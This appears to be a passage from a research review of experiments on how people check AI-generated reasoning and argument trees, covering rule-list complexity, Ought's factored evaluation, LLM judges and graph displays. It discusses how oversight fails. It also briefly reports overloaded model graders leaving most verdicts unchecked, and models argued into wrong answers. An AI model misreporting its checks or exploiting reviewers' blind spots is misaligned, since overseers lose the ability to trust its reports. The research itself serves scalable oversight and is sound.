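| Change to the list | Extra seconds, 2018 | Extra seconds, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
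| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 11.8 to 15.3 | 7.9 to 13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 |

Only the effects in the two rows on concepts were statistically significant for both meals and medicines in both studies. The time added by an extra rule was about two-thirds lower in the 2019 study than in the 2018 study, perhaps because the later figure averages over three tasks. In both studies, an extra repetition added much less time than an extra concept. Lage and colleagues point out that designers of rule-learning systems have tried to avoid repetition, and might do better to focus on length and new concepts.

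None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy in 2019. In 2018, accuracy with medicines fell significantly as lists got longer and rose significantly as they contained more concepts. Narayanan and colleagues describe the effects on accuracy as slight, but they may have been larger. They say their accuracy figures come from a logistic regression, yet the standard errors match an ordinary linear one, in which a weight of −0.017 per rule means a loss of 1.7 percentage points. If the regression was linear, going from two rules to ten lowered accuracy by about 14 points with medicines and 9 with meals, though the result for meals was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Since neither of the significant effects from 2018 reappeared in 2019, it would be unwise to rely on them much.

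Complexity probably had little effect on accuracy because participants could slow down. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that time limits made people much less accurate, because they guessed as time ran out rather than leave a question unanswered. In *Choosing Complexity* (2026), participants had 60 seconds to type letters according to a rule, and they made more mistakes when the rules were more complex. Complexity that mainly slowed people in the alien experiments will therefore probably cause errors for a reviewer with a deadline.

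The task affected accuracy more than the rules themselves did. Questions about a changed observation were the hardest. In the experiments on length, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer than predicting the recommendation, and participants got significantly more of them wrong. Reviewers of an argument tree often ask this sort of question. For example, to decide how much the price of electricity matters, the householder has to ask whether the answer would change if the price were lower.

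People also rated longer lists, and lists with more concepts, as harder to use. Lage and colleagues warn that these ratings may partly reflect pay, since Mechanical Turk workers who finish faster earn more per hour.

### Why naming a concept didn't help

Names slowed readers down, although both teams had expected them to save time. If the last rule in the example were spelled out, it would apply on a weekend when the alien is coughing or checking the news, so a reader who knows the alien is coughing could match it directly. With the name, the reader has to find the definition first.

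Some of the delay comes from length, because each definition adds a line. The lists contained three concepts on average, so naming them added three lines. At the 2018 rate of seconds per line, those lines account for 10 or 11 of the 12 to 15 extra seconds. At the 2019 rate, they account for only 3 or 4 of the 8 to 13 extra seconds. The rest may come from jumping between lines, and Narayanan and colleagues suggest testing whether highlighting the relevant terms would remove that part of the delay.

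In an argument tree, "the heating bill will fall" is in a similar position to "windy" because it sits between the conclusion and the facts about efficiency and price. Applying the experimental results literally would mean replacing it with one longer reason directly under the root: the pump is three times as efficient, but electricity costs four times as much as gas. For a branch this small, that might well be quicker to check.

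This may not apply to whole trees. "Windy" is an arbitrary label for a cough, whereas "the heating bill will fall" explains why the two facts matter to the householder. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) argues that intermediate concepts make rules easier to understand only if they mean something to the reader. In experiments with logic programs, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues found that comprehension depended on the program's complexity and on whether it contained invented concepts without meaningful names. But good names may be hard to supply. *On Cognitive Preferences* also cites an experiment in which encouraging people to think of meaningful names had no confirmed benefit.

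Intermediate claims also differ from definitions in that they can be wrong, so the reviewer has to judge them. This takes longer, but each claim gives the reviewer a specific place to record an objection. Neither study measured how well people located errors, so neither could have detected that benefit.

The rules also stayed on the screen, so participants had little need to remember them. Grouping facts into a chunk mainly helps when people have to rely on memory. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) got a different result in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, where participants did have to remember what they had read. The researchers showed 99 people two explained examples of, say, a slow-growing cactus, then asked them to classify six new plants without the explanations. Some explanations grouped details that led to the same result, such as "water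 or mud" for two kinds of habitat. Others left out details that made no difference, and some did both.

Grouping made people significantly more accurate than the full explanation. Leaving details out had no significant effect on accuracy by itself, but people who saw explanations with both changes answered faster than those who saw the full version. Each condition had only 15 to 44 people, and the overall effect on accuracy only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The groupings had no names, so the experiment supports clustering related facts but doesn't show whether labels help. It is the closest thing to a follow-up since 2025, and nobody appears to have replicated the alien experiments directly.

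### Depth and size in decision trees

Decision trees can show whether depth is harder for readers than size, which rule lists can't because they are nearly flat. A decision tree is a series of questions used to classify something, where each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the result. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, surveyed 69 researchers, staff and students in Slovenia and Croatia about trees that sort animals into classes such as birds and fish. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves, and the full survey had 98 questions.

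The survey separates the depth of the whole tree from the depth a reader must reach to answer a particular question. The depth a reader had to reach mattered more than the number of leaves or the number of branches at each fork. Going further down the tree to classify an animal significantly increased respondents' time in 13 of 18 comparisons but did not affect their accuracy, which was about 98%. The alien experiments showed the same pattern with a different kind of explanation.

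The depth of the whole tree hardly mattered when the number of leaves was the same. Respondents had no clear preference on average between two trees with nine leaves each, one with two levels and the other with four. But more than 90% found a tree with 4 leaves easier to understand than one with 10. Across 11 trees, difficulty ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.57 with depth.

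This is relevant to ArgLLM-App's two-level limit, but a reviewer judging an argument tree may need to read every branch, while a reader classifying an animal follows only one path. The closest task in the survey asked respondents to find an unusual property of a class, such as birds that can't fly, which meant scanning most of the tree. Respondents got only 73% right, and the number of leaves mattered more than in the other tasks. Data-mining experts got 89% right and students 64%, so practice helped a lot. These results further support limiting the total number of arguments instead of the number of levels.

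Respondents were slower and less accurate when checking negated statements, and negation had a larger effect than extra depth, leaves or branches. This counts against deep argument trees because working out how an attack on an attack affects the main claim is probably hard in a similar way, although an attack is not quite a negation.

Researchers who build decision trees still use depth and leaf counts as stand-ins for how well people understand them. *Literati* (2026), which describes a method for learning such trees, shows why these counts can mislead. On a rice dataset, allowing a more complex question at each fork produced a tree with 20 leaves that was as accurate as one with 40. But each question in the smaller tree is harder, and Piltaver and colleagues did not test trees of that kind.

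### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

Following an explanation is useful to a reviewer mainly as a way to catch wrong answers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this directly in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the calculation, which used either two facts about the apartment or eight. The two-fact calculation added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000.

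In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-fact calculation were the best at predicting the model's output. They had understood it. The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The calculation gives

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000,

which is far too high, because the model ignores how few bedrooms there are to go with the bathrooms. Participants who could see a calculation stayed closer to this bad estimate than those who couldn't. The published statistics imply a gap of roughly $37,000, so the effect was real but small, explaining less than 1% of the variation between people. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, found the same thing somewhat more strongly.

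Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues blame information overload, arguing that with so many numbers on the screen, people fail to notice when an apartment is unusual. Two further experiments fit that account. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants priced every apartment before they learned there was a model, and seeing the model's calculation did no detectable harm. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the calculation without the warning did worse on two unusual apartments, as before, but there was no significant difference when the warning was shown.

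The evidence that people overlooked the problem is stronger than the evidence that they were overloaded. The two-fact calculation contains only three fixed numbers, fewer than most estimates of how many items working memory can hold. If overload were the cause, eight facts should have made estimates clearly worse than two did, but in the first experiment the number of facts had no significant effect on estimates for the three-bathroom apartment. Estimates for ordinary apartments were worst with the longest calculation, but the researchers found this only in an analysis they had not planned.

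Another explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen or given. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own. Those who understood the calculation guessed high and may have kept their own estimates near that guess. The fourth experiment removed this step and the harm remained, so anchoring on their own guess can't fully explain it. A visible calculation might also make a number look better justified than it is. A warning that directly identifies the problem would counteract this effect as well as overload. The experiments measured estimates and confidence but not attention or mental effort, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

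For a reviewer, the kind of mistake matters more than the mechanism. The arithmetic was correct but left out a consideration, and being able to follow each step did not help people notice the omission. Asking reviewers for their own estimate before they see the AI's reasons is an easy precaution, and the third experiment gives some support for it.

Hiding an AI model's workings would not be enough to stop people from adopting its wrong suggestions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

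### From rule lists to a language model's prose

The alien experiments are a better guide to which features slow readers down than to how much time those features add. In the pilot studies, readers found rules easier to follow as a list than as paragraphs, so the same reasoning in prose would probably take longer. The lists also used colour to separate conditions from conclusions. Prose from a language model may use two terms for one thing, include irrelevant points, and leave readers to work out which sentence supports which.

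ArgLLM-App generates at most 73 arguments. At the 2018 rate of about 3.5 seconds per rule, a reviewer would need a little over four minutes for all 73. This is best treated as a minimum, because participants could skip rules that didn't apply to their alien, while a reviewer has to read every argument and ask whether it is true.

The reassuring result on accuracy transfers less well to AI-generated arguments. It comes from people who had passed a practice test, had no deadline and faced about ten rules at most. They could make up for complexity by slowing down, but the experiments don't show how long a list can get before that stops working. Participants also checked only whether an answer fit its explanation. A language model can give a wrong answer with reasons that fit it, and a reviewer who checked only the fit would accept it.

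An explanation may also not be worth the effort of reading. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) proposes a "cognitive window" for machine-learned rules. Rules do harm if they are too complex for people to absorb, and do no good unless applying them takes clearly less effort than solving the problem without them. The householder can compare heating costs with one division for the boiler and one for the heat pump, so several pages of prose about the bill would be worth reading only if they were very easy to check.

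## Ought's claim trees: giving each reviewer one step

Reviewers can also divide up a large argument, so that each checks one step without reading the rest. The argument could then grow without making anyone's job harder. The research organisation Ought tried this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an experiment that William Saunders and five colleagues published in January 2020. People wrote and judged the arguments, with no AI involved. The researchers hoped that ordinary readers would eventually be able to spot-check an expert's argument in a field they know nothing about.

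### Claims about film reviews

The experiment used film reviews by Roger Ebert. For each one, an expert (an Ought employee) read the whole review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. One example is "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, picked quotations from it that undermined each step of the argument.

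Every argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, they saw a layer of subclaims between the claim and the quotations. The only objections were rebuttal quotations of up to about 200 characters, whereas the trees in ArgLLM-App include opposing arguments with support of their own.

A depth-2 tree had about four steps. Each judge saw only one step and did not see the review. Those who judged the top step read the claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Those who judged a lower step read one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely that subclaim was to be true.

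In factored evaluation, Ought's term for this method, separate people judge the steps of an argument and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. Here, the rule rejected the whole claim if any step failed, however large the tree. In ArgLLM-App, by contrast, a correction at the bottom of a broad tree hardly changes the answer. The drawback of Ought's rule is that it treats every subclaim as essential, even one the argument could do without.

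At least four people judged each step. To combine their estimates into one verdict, the researchers took a chosen percentile and failed the step if that value was below a chosen threshold. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails at a threshold of 50%. A low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges.

### What the verdicts were worth

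The researchers built 51 trees and focused on the 49 that had enough judgements for every step. Of these, 24 had true claims and 25 had false ones. Together they had 207 steps at depth 2, and the judges made 2,722 judgements across the three depths.

Without any evidence, judges could not tell true claims from false ones. Their median estimate at depth 0 was 50% for both kinds, and when they had to choose, they got only 20 of the 51 claims right. The best results at each depth were as follows (the counts for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees):

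| Depth | False claims rejected | True claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 of 26 | 2 of 25 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 24 of 26 | 9 of 25 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 24 of 25 | 10 of 24 | 0.69 |

These figures are inflated because the researchers chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth. They looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. The same procedure gives an accuracy of 0.55 at depth 0, where judges were guessing, and rejecting every claim would have given 0.51. Three other settings at depth 2 gave accuracies of 0.55, 0.59 and 0.67.

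Ought could not show that depths 1 and 2 differed. In the table, depth 2 has 34 correct verdicts, one more than depth 1, on two fewer trees. Depth 2 also had a small advantage unrelated to its structure, because judges of its top step could read up to 600 characters of evidence, compared with 400 at depth 1.

At depth 2, the detection rate was 96%, but the false alarm rate was 58%. These rates came from a setting that rejected a step if roughly the most sceptical judge's estimate was below 23%, so one doubtful judge could be enough to reject a claim. A more even-handed rule would have missed too many false claims, because judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. Judges of the same step also disagreed widely, which is why small changes to the settings affected the results so much.

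The reviewers' estimates helped somewhat to distinguish false claims from true ones. When the researchers took the 25th percentile of each step's estimates, nine trees for false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one tree for a true claim. But the employees who wrote the claims also built the trees, knew the purpose of the experiment, and were told to pick claims that suited a two-level tree. Claims that people make for other reasons could well be harder to judge this way.

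### What a single step leaves out

To find out why the method failed, the researchers examined its mistakes at a more moderate setting, where it accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. Eight of the nine also had at least one step that was still complicated to judge after the argument was split up.

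One false claim was that the reviewer of a film banned in China was glad its political statement had reached the world despite the ban. Four subclaims supported it: the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Together these resemble the claim, but none of them covers whether the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the gap, and the second expert could not point it out, because a rebuttal had to be a quotation and nothing in the review directly contradicted the claim.

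A careful judge could have caught that mistake by comparing the fourth subclaim with the claim. In another tree, careful reading would not have helped. The claim was that a film features high-school activists, and it was supported by quotations in which a reviewer called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom was a college graduate, but the clues to their age were scattered through the review, and no short quotation captured them. A judge who reasoned perfectly from the quotations would have accepted the claim, and adding more judges would not have changed the result.

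Reviewers also rejected true claims when the context that supported them was spread over a page. Half of the twelve true claims they rejected rested on indirect or ambiguous evidence. One film review conveyed that the film was good through a long, sympathetic account of its heroine's bad days, but no single sentence said so, and a few short quotations could not reproduce the effect. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees also contributed to eight of the twelve rejections.

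The heat-pump tree could fail in the same way. If the branch about installation costs mentioned a cheaper night tariff, the reviewer judging the heating-bill step would never see it. Someone reading the whole tree could connect the tariff with the bill, though they might forget it.

Verdicts on separate pieces can also mislead when the pieces share a weakness. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in AI-generated research on whether an AI system is safe. If ten papers each point to safety but all rely on the same mistaken assumption, together they provide little more evidence than one. A reviewer who sees only one of the papers may accept the assumption as reasonable and cannot know how much else depends on it.

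Ought proposed allowing rebuttals to contain their own claims, which would have let the second expert state the flaw in the China argument. It also proposed simpler steps, but these would make the trees larger, which is a problem under the one-failure rule.

### Why the one-failure rule punishes size

Suppose judges wrongly reject 5% of sound steps, and that these mistakes are independent. They accept a sound tree with n steps only if they accept every step, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. That is 77% for 5 steps and 8% for 50. To accept 90% of sound 50-step trees, judges could wrongly reject at most about one sound step in 500.

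A rejection is also less informative when the tree is large. Suppose one step in a tree is faulty and its judge notices the fault half the time. With 5 steps, the rule rejects 59% of such trees and 23% of sound ones, so a rejection is some evidence of a fault. With 50 steps, it rejects 96% of faulty trees and 92% of sound ones. It catches nearly all the faulty trees, but mostly because of false alarms on sound steps.

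The usual remedy is to have several people judge each step and take the majority verdict. The table shows how often sound trees then pass review, again assuming that reviewers independently make mistakes 5% of the time. The last row uses a depth-5 tree because Ought suggested that trees of that depth should eventually work for a wider range of claims. This tree has 121 steps, with three subclaims per claim, about the breadth of the trees in the experiment.

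| Steps in the tree | One judge per step | Three judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 96% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 70% | 94% |
| 121 | 0.2% | 41% | 87% |

With five judges per step, the largest tree needs 605 judgements, or about ten hours of work at a minute each, which would be reasonable for an important decision. A more serious problem is that a majority vote overrides minority doubts even when they are right. If each judge has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle omission, a majority of five has only a 16% chance of noticing it. Letting any one of the five reject the step raises the chance of catching the omission to 83%, but the judges then wrongly reject 23% of sound steps. The best setting in the experiment was close to this second rule, which helps explain why it rejected so many true claims.

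Real mistakes are rarely independent. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove a version of the rule that doesn't assume independence. In their model, a person questions an AI system about a claim and rejects it as soon as one check fails. Suppose that in every round, whatever has happened before, the AI answers adequately with probability at least a, and the person then checks the answer correctly with probability at least c. A true claim then survives n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. Adding checks helps guard against false claims, but each one is another chance to wrongly reject a true claim.

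They also work out when splitting a review is worthwhile. In their example, a person has a fixed amount of effort to spend on checking a matrix multiplication. Because people slip up in long calculations, redoing it in one go would let through a wrong answer up to 6.2% of the time. Five quick random tests lower that limit to 3.3%, but they also lower the guaranteed chance of accepting a right answer from 94% to 91%. These figures depend on how taxing each task is assumed to be. If the full calculation is half as taxing as assumed, redoing it in one go lets through almost as few wrong answers as the five tests (up to 3.4%) and has a higher guaranteed chance of accepting a right one (97%).

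This approach requires knowing how likely a check is to expose a false claim. We know this for the matrix tests, but not for a judge reading two quotations. Even when the chance is known, it may be too small to help. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who checks a schedule against a list of requirements by picking one requirement at random each time. If the schedule fails one requirement out of 100, the organiser needs about 300 picks to have a 95% chance of finding the failure, so checking all 100 would be quicker.

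### Splitting the work among language models

Most tests since 2025 have used language models as judges. These tests offer only indirect evidence about people, but they can separate effects that the film experiment mixed together.

One of these is overload. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, had models grade long submissions against checklists. They measured agreement with experts' grades using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When Claude Opus 4.8 graded all 116 criteria for one submission in a single request, its kappa was 0.60. Dividing the criteria among separate requests raised kappa to 0.79, while giving the single request as much computing power as the split version made no difference. When an audit required overloaded models to state what they had checked, they reported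 leaving 73% to 84% of their verdicts unchecked.

Every request still included the whole submission, so these judges had shorter checklists but kept the context that the film judges lacked. Judging criteria in groups of 32 reached a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for one criterion at a time, and used about one twenty-third as much input. In most tests, splitting individual criteria into smaller questions either didn't help or made results worse. Dividing the work also brought little or no gain when a model could settle each item by reading it directly, or when the checklist was short enough for the model to handle anyway.

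Another approach is to give each step the context it needs. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues had a model rewrite mathematical proofs as short modules, each stating its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. A model then checked each module separately, assuming that any earlier results the module relied on were correct. In one competition proof, an early result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this as proof that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign. The checker detected the difference when the two statements were side by side in one module.

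On 16 research-level proofs in which mathematicians had identified 24 errors, the method found 66% of the errors in a single run, compared with 54% for a model that read the whole proof. About the same share of objections was correct in both cases. On competition problems, judging the original steps one at a time, without rewriting them, did worse than the full method. Rewriting helped even when a model checked the entire proof at once, so stating the premises matters at least as much as isolating the steps. But rewriting can introduce mistakes. On a set of 100 flawed research papers, the method still missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

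*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested the one-failure rule. A model checked a whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejected the proof if any of up to seven checks failed. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad solutions, the share of flawed proofs it caught rose from about 66% to 82%, while the share of sound proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%. If all seven checks had been independent and as error-prone as the first, only 55% of sound proofs would have been accepted. The actual loss was much smaller, probably because the model repeatedly raised false alarms on the same proofs, or raised fewer when it focused on part of a proof.

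Some of those rejections were correct. The researchers read 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini had rejected a proof that human graders had passed, and found a serious error in 10, a minor error in 6, and no basis for the objection in 4. With a smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. The rule therefore depends heavily on judges who seldom object without good reason. The film judges disagreed so much that they probably didn't meet that standard.

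Splitting can also replace one kind of error with another. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), requiring models to break the evidence down before giving a verdict at best halved how often they wrongly picked a side when the evidence conflicted. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it removed 17 of these errors but added 11 in which the model reported a conflict where there was none. How a program combines the verdicts also matters. In a small test with a single weak judge, *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) found that separate checks helped when the program used them to sort answers into groups, but not when it added them into one score.

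### Whether deeper trees helped

Ought wanted to show that accuracy improves as trees get deeper, and eventually to judge claims about whole collections of books. No later experiment appears to have given separate people the steps of a tree with more than two levels, so it is still unknown whether that would work. Bowkis and colleagues point out that experts will still disagree about some parts of a hard problem, and they regard it as an open question how often the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

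*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on depth. It tested chains of criticism with 32 people. One person answered a question, another compared two such answers, a third compared two of those critiques, and so on. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 66% for the initial answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at successive levels of criticism. Part of the gain came from involving more people, since a majority vote among five initial answers reached 82%.

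The pattern was less clear when AI models wrote the answers and the earlier critiques. The experiment covered two subjects and two models. In three of the four combinations, people judging at the third level of criticism were 2 to 5 percentage points less accurate than those at the second, and in the fourth they were 8 points more accurate. These differences are too small to show that a third level reduces accuracy, but the results don't show steady improvement. Participants could also read everything from the earlier levels, so the experiment tested the effect of adding levels, not of limiting each person to part of the argument.

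Deeper trees require many more checks, even if judges make no mistakes. If every question splits into q smaller ones and this happens d times, checking every question at the bottom takes qᵈ checks, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes. AI debate avoids most of these checks by having opponents choose which branch the judge checks.

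## Reasoning shown as text or as a graph: two controlled studies

Splitting an argument among several people gives each person less to check but hides context they may need. Another approach is to give one reviewer the whole argument and change how it is displayed. Language models usually write their reasoning in paragraphs, so a reader checking a claim must search the text for the statements that support it. A graph puts each statement in a box and draws a line from it to whatever it supports. Two recent experiments compared these formats by giving people faulty reasoning and recording how often they noticed the errors.

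### Planted errors in school arithmetic

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 125 undergraduates on arithmetic word problems meant for schoolchildren. One problem asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The room is 5 feet by 10 feet, so the answer is 50. Each student read ten worked solutions of four to seven steps, decided whether each one was correct and, if it wasn't, entered the step where it went wrong. There were nine types of mistake, such as a slip in the arithmetic, a wrong unit conversion or a missing step.

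A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, laid out the solutions in four formats, and each student saw only one. Plain text gave the steps as paragraphs. Interactive text showed one step at a time, with buttons for moving back and forth. The code format resembled a short computer program in which each line calculates a new value. The graph put quantities in boxes and connected them with lines from left to right. For example, lines would lead from the number of tiles and the size of a tile to the width of the bathroom.

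| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step named correctly | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The verdicts are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution incorrect without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any of the four groups. A format could also have raised scores just by making students more suspicious. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often students rejected correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio to cover all nine types of error, and thought that matching them with nine correct solutions, for a total of 18, would tire people out.

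Error localisation is the better measure because suspicion alone doesn't help anyone find the faulty step. Someone who rejected everything and then guessed at the faulty step would be right between one time in seven and one time in four. Students with the graph named it correctly 85.2% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than students with plain text.

The paper doesn't specify whether these percentages cover all the wrong solutions or only those that students rejected. If they cover only the rejected ones, students noticed and located a smaller share of all the errors. That share would be about 49% with plain text and 73% with the graph, assuming students rejected wrong solutions at roughly the rate given by their overall verdict scores. In either case, students located a much larger share of the errors with the graph.

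The published statistics also contain mistakes. The researchers used a Kruskal–Wallis test to check whether the four formats differed overall, and they report the same result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, localisation and time. Three different sets of measurements would almost never give identical values, so at least two are probably copying errors. The result for time is especially doubtful because the averages differ by less than seven seconds, individual times had a standard deviation of around 40 seconds, and no two formats differed significantly when compared directly. For one comparison on localisation, they also report a Mann–Whitney U of 300.8, although that statistic can only be a whole number or end in .5. The graph probably did help with localisation, since the direct comparison with plain text was highly significant (p < 0.001), but the exact figures need rechecking.

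The graph itself may account for only part of the gain. All three interactive formats kept the problem on screen beside the solution, listed its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour, none of which plain text did. Interactive text had all these aids but no graph, and it closed about two-thirds of the gap in localisation. The three interactive formats did not differ significantly on verdicts. A designer who can't produce a good graph could therefore probably get much of the benefit from colour, a summary and step-by-step display.

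Undergraduates can also solve school arithmetic themselves. A student who has worked out that the bathroom measures 50 square feet knows that a solution ending in 100 is wrong and only has to find the mistake. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how well people can check reasoning they could not have produced themselves.

### Argument maps for logic puzzles

Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison between graphs and text in their experiment with Graphionale. A language model, GPT-5.4, builds an argument map of the reasons for an answer. The program then presents the map either as a graph with collapsible branches or as text with headings and bullet points. Both versions contain the same statements, but the graph shortens each one to a few words and shows the full sentence only when the reader points at it, so the experiment tested condensed wording as well as layout.

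Of the 204 participants, 107 worked on verbal problems and 97 on visual puzzles. About half of each group saw graphs and the rest saw text. The hard verbal problems involved putting seven objects in order from a list of clues, or keeping track of seven objects as people swapped them. The visual puzzles involved choosing the picture that completed a pattern. For each of 15 problems, participants gave an answer, read the AI's reasons and then gave a final answer. In five of the problems, the reasons supported a wrong answer.

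On the hard verbal problems, graphs reduced over-trust by 19.9 percentage points. They also raised error correction (rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the right one) by 18.2 points. Each participant saw four hard problems with faulty reasons, so people with graphs accepted about 0.8 fewer wrong answers on average.

Graphs had no detectable benefit on the easy verbal problems. But only one of those problems had faulty reasons, so this comparison uses only one answer per person. That is too little evidence to conclude that graphs help only on hard problems.

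Overall judgement improved less. On the hard verbal problems, the share of appropriate decisions (accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones) rose by 5.7 points, which was not quite significant. The fall in over-trust alone should have added about 8 points, because four of the ten hard problems had faulty reasoning. Participants with graphs therefore probably also rejected sound reasoning slightly more often.

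The faulty reasons may also have been easier to spot than those a reviewer would normally see. To produce them, the researchers picked a wrong answer at random and had the model argue for it. Of the 60 such graphs they examined, half contained a conclusion that didn't follow from the evidence, and 43% contained evidence that was false or otherwise flawed. When a capable model makes a mistake without being told to argue for a wrong answer, its reasoning may have fewer visible flaws.

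For the visual puzzles, the results went the other way:

| Effect of graphs compared with text | All verbal problems | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected | 12.7 points more | 23.3 points fewer |
| Time per problem | No significant difference | 8.5 seconds less |
| Satisfaction, on a seven-point scale | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |
| Reported effort, on a seven-point scale | 0.53 higher | 0.94 higher |

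People who saw graphs for the visual puzzles also rejected correct answers 18.6 points more often. Wang and colleagues think the graph didn't suit the task. Someone might read in one box that the shapes on the left cycle through medium, small and large, and would then have to find those shapes in the picture and compare them. The graph shows how the statements depend on one another, but the hard part is checking each statement against the image. Participants, including many of those who read text, wanted highlights on the picture itself.

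On visual puzzles, people did worse with graphs than with text, but they found the graphs more engaging and helpful and spent less time on them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the neat structure made people feel they understood, and that this feeling replaced checking. On verbal problems, graphs improved people's judgement, but people rated them harder to use and thought they had learned less from them.

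About 18% of the people who used the verbal graphs objected to the complex branching, compared with 8% of those who used graphs for visual puzzles. They asked for fewer boxes and shorter chains of reasoning. About 23% of the verbal-graph users said their confidence in the design depended on whether the AI had reasoned correctly, compared with 6% for the visual puzzles. One participant wrote that after a single error "it's hard to follow the logic", and stopped trusting the AI to give a correct answer. Reviewers need to see such errors, even though finding them doesn't make the tool pleasant to use.

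The benefit also varied with how much participants enjoy problems that need a lot of thought, which they rated before the experiment. Graphs reduced over-trust more in the half with higher ratings, but also made that half more likely to reject correct answers. The other half showed no reliable benefit on the verbal problems. Wang and colleagues treat this split as exploratory, but the result suggests that a graph won't help reviewers much if they aren't inclined to study it.

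### Traces with a hundred steps

The solutions in Zhou's experiment had at most seven steps, but reasoning traces from current models can have more than a hundred. In these traces, unlike in Zhou's solutions, a model may abandon a method, return to an earlier result and check the same sum several times, so a wrong step early in the trace may not affect the answer.

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from the model DeepSeek-R1. The problem was about a woman who sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The total is 48 + 24 = 72, yet about 65% of the steps in the trace went to checking and refining the answer. In a trace about the dates of a medieval war, the share was 88%. One participant noticed that the model had solved all three problems in the study before it started checking.

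ReTrace uses a second language model to sort a reasoning trace into up to four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the answer. The second model also summarises each phase, and the reader can open a phase to see its parts and then the original sentences. This turns dozens of sentences into a few chunks, but the reader relies on the second model to group and summarise them correctly unless they check the original text.

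Eighteen people each used the raw text and two visual layouts, one with nested blocks and the other with a timeline. They wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with either layout, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2 instead of 1. They reported a significantly lower workload with the blocks, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the layouts to the raw text. But they judged the final answer no better with the layouts, as 17 were right with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. They weren't significantly faster either. The problems were so easy that they left almost no room for improvement, and the study therefore can't show whether the layouts would help people catch errors in harder ones.

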